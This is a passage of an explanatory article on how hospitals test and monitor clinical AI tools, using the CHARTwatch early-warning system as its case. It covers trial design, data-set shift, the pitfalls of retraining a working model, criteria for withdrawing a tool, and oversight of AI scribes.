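Accounts of when the team chose to randomize the trial conflict. According to the preprint, the published protocol described a time-series study with non-randomized controls, and the team switched to cluster randomization before starting. According to the supplement to the Nature Medicine version, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), the cluster-randomized design was part of the original proposal. Either way, the team chose randomization before the trial began, so the results cannot have influenced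 the choice.

### When a trial is practical

The CONCERN trial included more admissions than the ward at St. Michael's would have in 15 years, and it ran through the same pandemic. It had resources that few hospitals have, including grants from the US National Institutes of Health, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Mamdani and co-authors were therefore right that one ward could not run an adequate trial, but that is no reason for a group of hospitals to go without one. Their 2021 guide called for networks of hospitals to test such tools together.

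Even a trial run across a network can miss a modest fall in deaths. When just under 1% of patients die under usual care, a trial of 60,000 patients has 80% power only if deaths fall by a little over a fifth, and the clustering of patients within units lowers that power. The 10% fall that the CHARTwatch team originally hoped for would have been too small for the CONCERN trial to detect reliably.

Hospitals can also build randomization into a launch. In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually gets the tool, but in random order, so units still waiting serve as controls. St. Michael's gave CHARTwatch to two medical teams in August 2020 and to the other three in September. Randomizing the order and leaving several months between steps would have allowed a comparison of teams with and without the tool during the pandemic. Five teams on one service would have been too few to determine whether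 CHARTwatch reduced deaths, but the trial might have shown whether alerts led to faster treatment.

Small trials can mislead in either direction. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* assigned 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital to have their alerts either sent to a rapid response team or hidden. Almost equal shares were transferred to intensive care (17.8% and 18.2%), but with so few patients the trial could easily have missed a one-third reduction in transfers. A sepsis trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues, included in a review by Kosmidis and colleagues, found that mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with a machine learning alert. It had only 142 patients, and an effect that large from an alert alone is hard to believe. Scott and colleagues later tested a different sepsis tool over 1,331 visits to four pediatric emergency departments, and 39.0%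 of children received early treatment when the tool was used, compared with 38.9% when it was not.

Researchers are asking the same question outside hospitals. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reports on a study of clinicians at Penda Health clinics in Nairobi who used AI to check their work. The story's headline question is whether patients benefited.

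Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who both study machine learning in health care, argued in 2026 that adoption of these tools has outpaced the evidence that they help. The review by Kosmidis and colleagues gives this view some support. It found ten studies published between January 2015 and June 2026 that tested the effects of a machine learning tool relevant to nursing, though it omitted the CONCERN trial. Only four of the ten assigned people or units at random, and one of those four was about training nurses, not treating patients. Of the six studies without random assignment, all but the CHARTwatch study had at least one statistically significant controlled result.

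## Monitoring a tool after launch

Silent testing and outcome studies show how well a tool worked while it was being studied. It may do worse later because most models stay fixed while the hospital changes. Mamdani and co-authors explain in their 2021 papers that a typical model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. But the inputs can change, and so can what they imply about a patient.

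Data-set shift is a change in patients, practice or measurement that makes live data differ from the training data. Model drift is a change in the model's performance over time, often because of data-set shift. Data-set shift can happen without model drift. For example, if more patients arrive at night, a model that relies on blood tests may still predict as well as before.

### How new data can mislead a model

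The 2021 papers list several causes of data-set shift. A hospital's patients may become more ethnically diverse, or the hospital may start using the tool at a second site. Doctors may change how they treat a disease, so that a warning sign no longer indicates the same risk. The record system may add a new category to a variable, such as a new type of admission, that was not in the model's training data. Staff may also leave a field blank more often. CHARTwatch fills gaps with the last known reading, so it would keep producing scores from increasingly old readings.

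The early warning system now covers new kinds of patients. In CP24's *‘Predicts if somebody is going to die’* (2026), Mamdani says it monitors general medicine and general surgery patients at both St. Michael's and St. Joseph's Health Centre. A fast heart rate may mean something different a few hours after an operation than it does in a patient with pneumonia, so a system that was accurate on the original ward may not be accurate on a surgical one.

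The 2021 paper on deployment problems describes three kinds of unsuitable data. Some data have nothing to do with the task, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a model that reads chest X-rays. Some are relevant but badly prepared, like the kidney ultrasound files in the wrong format at the Hospital for Sick Children. Others show a disease or a group of patients missing from the training data. The model usually makes a prediction anyway, unless its developers have added a check. One check reconstructs each image and compares the copy with the original. Because the software reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, a large difference is a reason to withhold the prediction. Developers need examples of unsuitable images to build this check, so it may miss problems they did not anticipate.

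A model can also learn a shortcut. Suppose developers combine chest X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of patients have the disease at one but only 5% at the other. The model can score well by recognizing which hospital took the image. It will still score well on test images from the same two hospitals, but fail at a third hospital or after one of the two replaces its scanner. Mamdani and co-authors recommend testing models on data chosen to expose such failures, for example data balanced by patients' age or region.

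### The recommended checks

Mamdani and co-authors advise hospitals to automate monitoring where they can and run it on a schedule. One check tracks how often each value of a variable occurs and alerts the team when the pattern changes. This check could have caught the sodium error in CHARTwatch's silent test, because the software would have reported nearly every sodium result as missing. A crash alarm would have missed the error, since the program was running normally.

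Checks on inputs are faster than checks on accuracy because they don't depend on what happens to patients. At the rates seen in live use, CHARTwatch would flag about 50 patients a month on the ward, and about 13 of them would die or need intensive care. By chance alone, the PPV for a single month could range from about 14% to 38%. If the true PPV fell from 26% to 20%, the team would need eight or nine months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

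The 2021 papers also recommend comparing the model's performance on new and old data and investigating any differences. Outcome definitions may need updating too. If a hospital starts giving a treatment on the ward that it used to give only in intensive care, fewer patients will be transferred, and the model's alerts will look less accurate even though patients are just as sick.

Regular review by clinicians helps because they often hear about such changes before they appear in the data. Someone in the laboratory knew in advance about the new troponin test that disrupted CHARTwatch's silent test. The last recommendation is to retrain the model regularly on recent data, but this carries risks that are easy to overlook.

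### CHARTwatch's first 19 months

The hospital launched CHARTwatch in stages, which limited how many patients an undiscovered fault could affect. The rollout began with two medical teams, then extended to the other teams, and then to the nurses and the palliative care service. The system was fully running by October 20, 2020. A committee of doctors, nurses and data specialists met weekly at first and monthly once the system was stable. According to Pou-Prom and colleagues, the committee monitored sensitivity, positive predictive value, the number of alerts, the outcomes in each risk group and how often staff took vital signs after an alert.

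| Measure, August 2020 to March 2022 | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC for death or intensive care, any time in the stay | 0.759 |
| AUC for death or intensive care, next 48 hours | 0.753 |
| PPV for death or intensive care | 0.257 |
| Mean alerts per day | 2.6 |
| Days with no alerts | 56 of 584 |
| Time the system was running | 99.6% |

The overall AUC was close to the silent period's 0.786, and the 48-hour figure was much better than the earlier 0.626. These results suggest that the model's performance did not drop when it moved to live use. But each figure combines all 19 months, so it could hide a gradual decline. It could also hide poor performance in a small group of patients.

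CHARTwatch was down for 52.5 hours, 32.5 of them unplanned. At 2.6 alerts a day, it would normally have sent about six alerts in that time. If the hourly data collection fails, it can use data up to three hours old. The team also prepared emails to tell staff when the system was down and when it was working again, because staff might otherwise take a lack of alerts to mean that no patient was at high risk. Pou-Prom and colleagues want official guidance to cover such plans, which the ten principles published by Canadian, US and British regulators do not mention.

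Staff feedback showed that a few patients were triggering a very large number of alerts, even with the 48-hour gap between pages. This had not been apparent from the average number of alerts. In March 2022 the team began silencing alerts after a patient's fifth, but the handover software and emails still showed the patient as high risk.

### Tracking what staff do

If deaths do not fall after a launch, the model may be flagging the wrong patients and need more work. Or staff may not be responding to the alerts, in which case they need training or a simpler care pathway. If the predictions and the response are both good, the pathway itself may not help. A team that monitors only the model cannot tell which of these is the problem.

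CHARTwatch's team measured the response to alerts by how often staff checked vital signs, because doctors have to order the extra checks and nurses have to carry them out. The share of alerts that met the standard for these checks rose from 65% to 74%, but Pou-Prom and colleagues define that standard inconsistently. In their methods, they require vital signs every four hours, or about six sets a day, but in their results they count patients with at least four sets, so a patient whom nurses checked every six hours would pass.

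The weekly figures varied with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, about what chance would produce with 18 alerts a week, so one bad week is weak evidence of a problem. The nine-point rise is harder to attribute to chance, but it does not show whether doctors arrived on time or gave the right treatment. The team acknowledged that routine data lack this detail and suggested reviewing patients' charts or interviewing clinicians.

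### Why retraining can harm a working tool

An effective warning system changes the outcomes it predicts. If CHARTwatch flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care, and prompt treatment prevents 10 of those 30 from deteriorating, only 20 will deteriorate.

| | Ordinary care | Prompt care after alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Deteriorate | 30 | 20 |
| Do not deteriorate | 70 | 80 |
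| Measured PPV | 30% | 20% |

The measured PPV falls from 30% to 20% because the tool is working. A failing model could produce the same fall, so the committee cannot interpret the PPV without knowing how staff responded.

Retraining makes this measurement problem dangerous to patients. In the new records, 20% of such patients deteriorate, but without the alerts the figure would have been 30%. A model trained on these records therefore underestimates their risk, and the better the original tool worked, the larger the underestimate. If the alarm threshold is a 25% risk, the retrained model stops flagging these patients, staff stop giving them prompt care, and the deterioration rate returns to 30%.

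Alerts can also inflate the PPV. An alert prompts doctors to consider intensive care, and a transfer to intensive care is one of the events that CHARTwatch predicts. If doctors transfer five of the other 70 patients as a precaution, the PPV rises by five percentage points although the predictions are no better. CHARTwatch's PPV for death or intensive care was higher in live use than in the silent test, but extra transfers, the pandemic or chance could each have contributed.

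Pou-Prom and colleagues were exploring proxy labels as a remedy. A proxy label would mark some flagged patients as high risk in the training data although they neither died nor went to intensive care. For example, the team might apply one to patients who recovered only after urgent treatment. But doctors may have given that treatment because of the alert, in which case the label would partly reflect the model's own prediction. The 2021 papers describe a similar risk, that a model trained on past blood transfusions learns to copy doctors' habits, good or bad. Experts could review the cases and judge which patients had been in danger, but that takes time and the experts may disagree.

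A team could instead train only on records from before the launch, but these become outdated. It could also withhold some alerts at random to see what happens without them, but that is hard to justify if staff believe the alerts save lives. Pou-Prom and colleagues, including Mamdani, describe the problem as unsolved and call for methods to keep deployed models accurate. The 2021 advice to retrain regularly therefore needs a caveat, since it does not mention the risk.

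The problem does not affect every tool. In an interview with MindSea, Mamdani described a model that forecasts how many patients will come to the emergency department. COVID-19 made its forecasts inaccurate for about a week before it recalibrated. Such a model is much safer to update, because calling in extra nurses does not change how many people fall ill, and the hospital soon learns how many patients came.

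### Retraining only when the data shift

A hospital can also wait to retrain a model until monitoring detects a shift. Vallijah Subasri, Elham Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this approach in a JAMA Network Open study, which York University's *New research finds specific learning strategies can enhance AI model effectiveness* (2025) summarizes. They built a model to predict deaths in hospital, using data from 143,049 patient encounters at seven large hospitals in the Toronto area. The alarms for data-set shift did not require data on patients' outcomes, so they could go off before the team had measured any loss of accuracy.

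The researchers found shifts in patients' demographics, where patients had come from, the type of hospital and important laboratory tests. Not all of these shifts were harmful. A model trained at community hospitals performed worse when it was moved to academic hospitals, but a model moved in the other direction did not. This may be because academic hospitals see a wider range of illness. Since a shift can be harmless, an alarm should prompt a check on the model's performance before anyone retrains it.

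Updating the model after an alarm improved its performance over time, including during the pandemic. Models adapted to one type of hospital also performed better than models trained on all the hospitals together. York University does not say how large either improvement was.

These findings support retraining a model when there is evidence that it needs it, but they do not settle the problem of retraining CHARTwatch. The researchers used existing records, and their model sent no alerts to the doctors treating those patients, so its predictions could not change the outcomes. In a hospital already using a warning system, a data-shift alarm can show that the data have changed but not whether the new records are safe to use for retraining. Waiting for an alarm should at least mean retraining less often. A retrained model also needs its own silent test, and the old model's alerts will affect the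 results while staff keep receiving them.

### When to withdraw a tool

Monitoring should also show whether a tool is still worth using. Mamdani told MindSea that staff who propose a project at Unity Health must name the outcome it will improve and estimate by how much. He said that if they promise a 10% fall in deaths and monitoring shows little or no fall, it would be "irresponsible for us to continue using" the tool, so the team either finds out why or shuts it down.

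The rule is sensible but hard to apply to deaths on a single ward. At St. Michael's, a 10% fall would mean about 24 fewer deaths a year, but the yearly total can vary by about 30 in either direction by chance. A team that followed the rule too strictly could scrap a useful tool or keep one that doesn't help. The rule works better for a tool like the one that assigns nurses, since managers can see within weeks whether it saves time.

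Monitoring also requires staff. Unity Health had a team of 30 data scientists, who took turns being on call in case a data connection failed at 2 a.m. When about half a dozen other hospitals asked for the emergency department forecast, Mamdani's team sent them the code, but the hospitals had nobody who could run it. Unity Health could not afford to maintain it for them.

Companies now sell monitoring services to hospitals. *Signal 1's AI platform adopted by New York's Mount Sinai Health System* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Signal 1, which acquired CHARTwatch, will help Mount Sinai monitor its AI. Mamdani and other CHARTwatch inventors have declared an interest in Signal 1 and may gain if hospitals buy such services. Hospitals still need to monitor their AI. *Canada's AI health revolution is here. Is our health-care system ready?* (Temerty Medicine, 2026) describes a 2026 panel discussion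 that included Mamdani. Participants noted that hospital budgets often assume one-time purchases, whereas systems that keep learning need continuing investment.

### AI scribes and language models

The 2021 papers were written for prediction models, but many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. A scribe does not predict an event, so the team cannot calculate a PPV and must instead compare the note with what the patient and doctor said. The note may contain a misheard drug name, leave out a symptom or include something nobody mentioned.

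In *From principles to practice*, Ko (2026) recommends different controls for prediction models and tools that generate text. For prediction models, the priorities include calibration, drift and the burden of alerts. For tools that generate text, they include tracing statements to their source, controlling invented content, tracking software versions and having a person check the output. Tracking versions matters because a supplier's update to a language model can change the notes it produces even if the hospital's patients and practices stay the same.

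Mamdani told CP24 that AI scribes can mishear patients and that physicians still need to review the notes. He also said that scribes save physicians three to four hours a week, and that more than 80% of physicians find the benefit outweighs the trouble of reviewing. Review can catch errors in individual notes, but monitoring the tool also requires someone to record the corrections and look for patterns. Otherwise, many doctors could fix the same mistake without anyone learning that a software update had caused it.

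Physicians will also miss some errors. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy. They are right, and review is especially weak against omissions, which a tired doctor has to notice from memory. That is a reason to measure how often errors get through, for example by comparing a random sample of approved notes with the recordings, if patients have agreed to let the hospital keep them. The sample could also include notes that doctors wrote themselves, which contain errors too.

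Ontario's privacy commissioner advises monitoring AI scribes over time, according to the University of Ottawa's *AI Scribes Cut Documentation Time, Helping Doctors Stay Present and Engaged*. The governance framework that Mamdani co-wrote also covers automated note-taking, generative AI and systems that act autonomously. T-CAIREM says that a system approved for drafting notes may need an entirely different assessment before a hospital uses it to recommend treatment. Hospitals need to monitor both how well a language model performs and how staff use it, because a doctor can start asking it for treatment advice without any change to the software.
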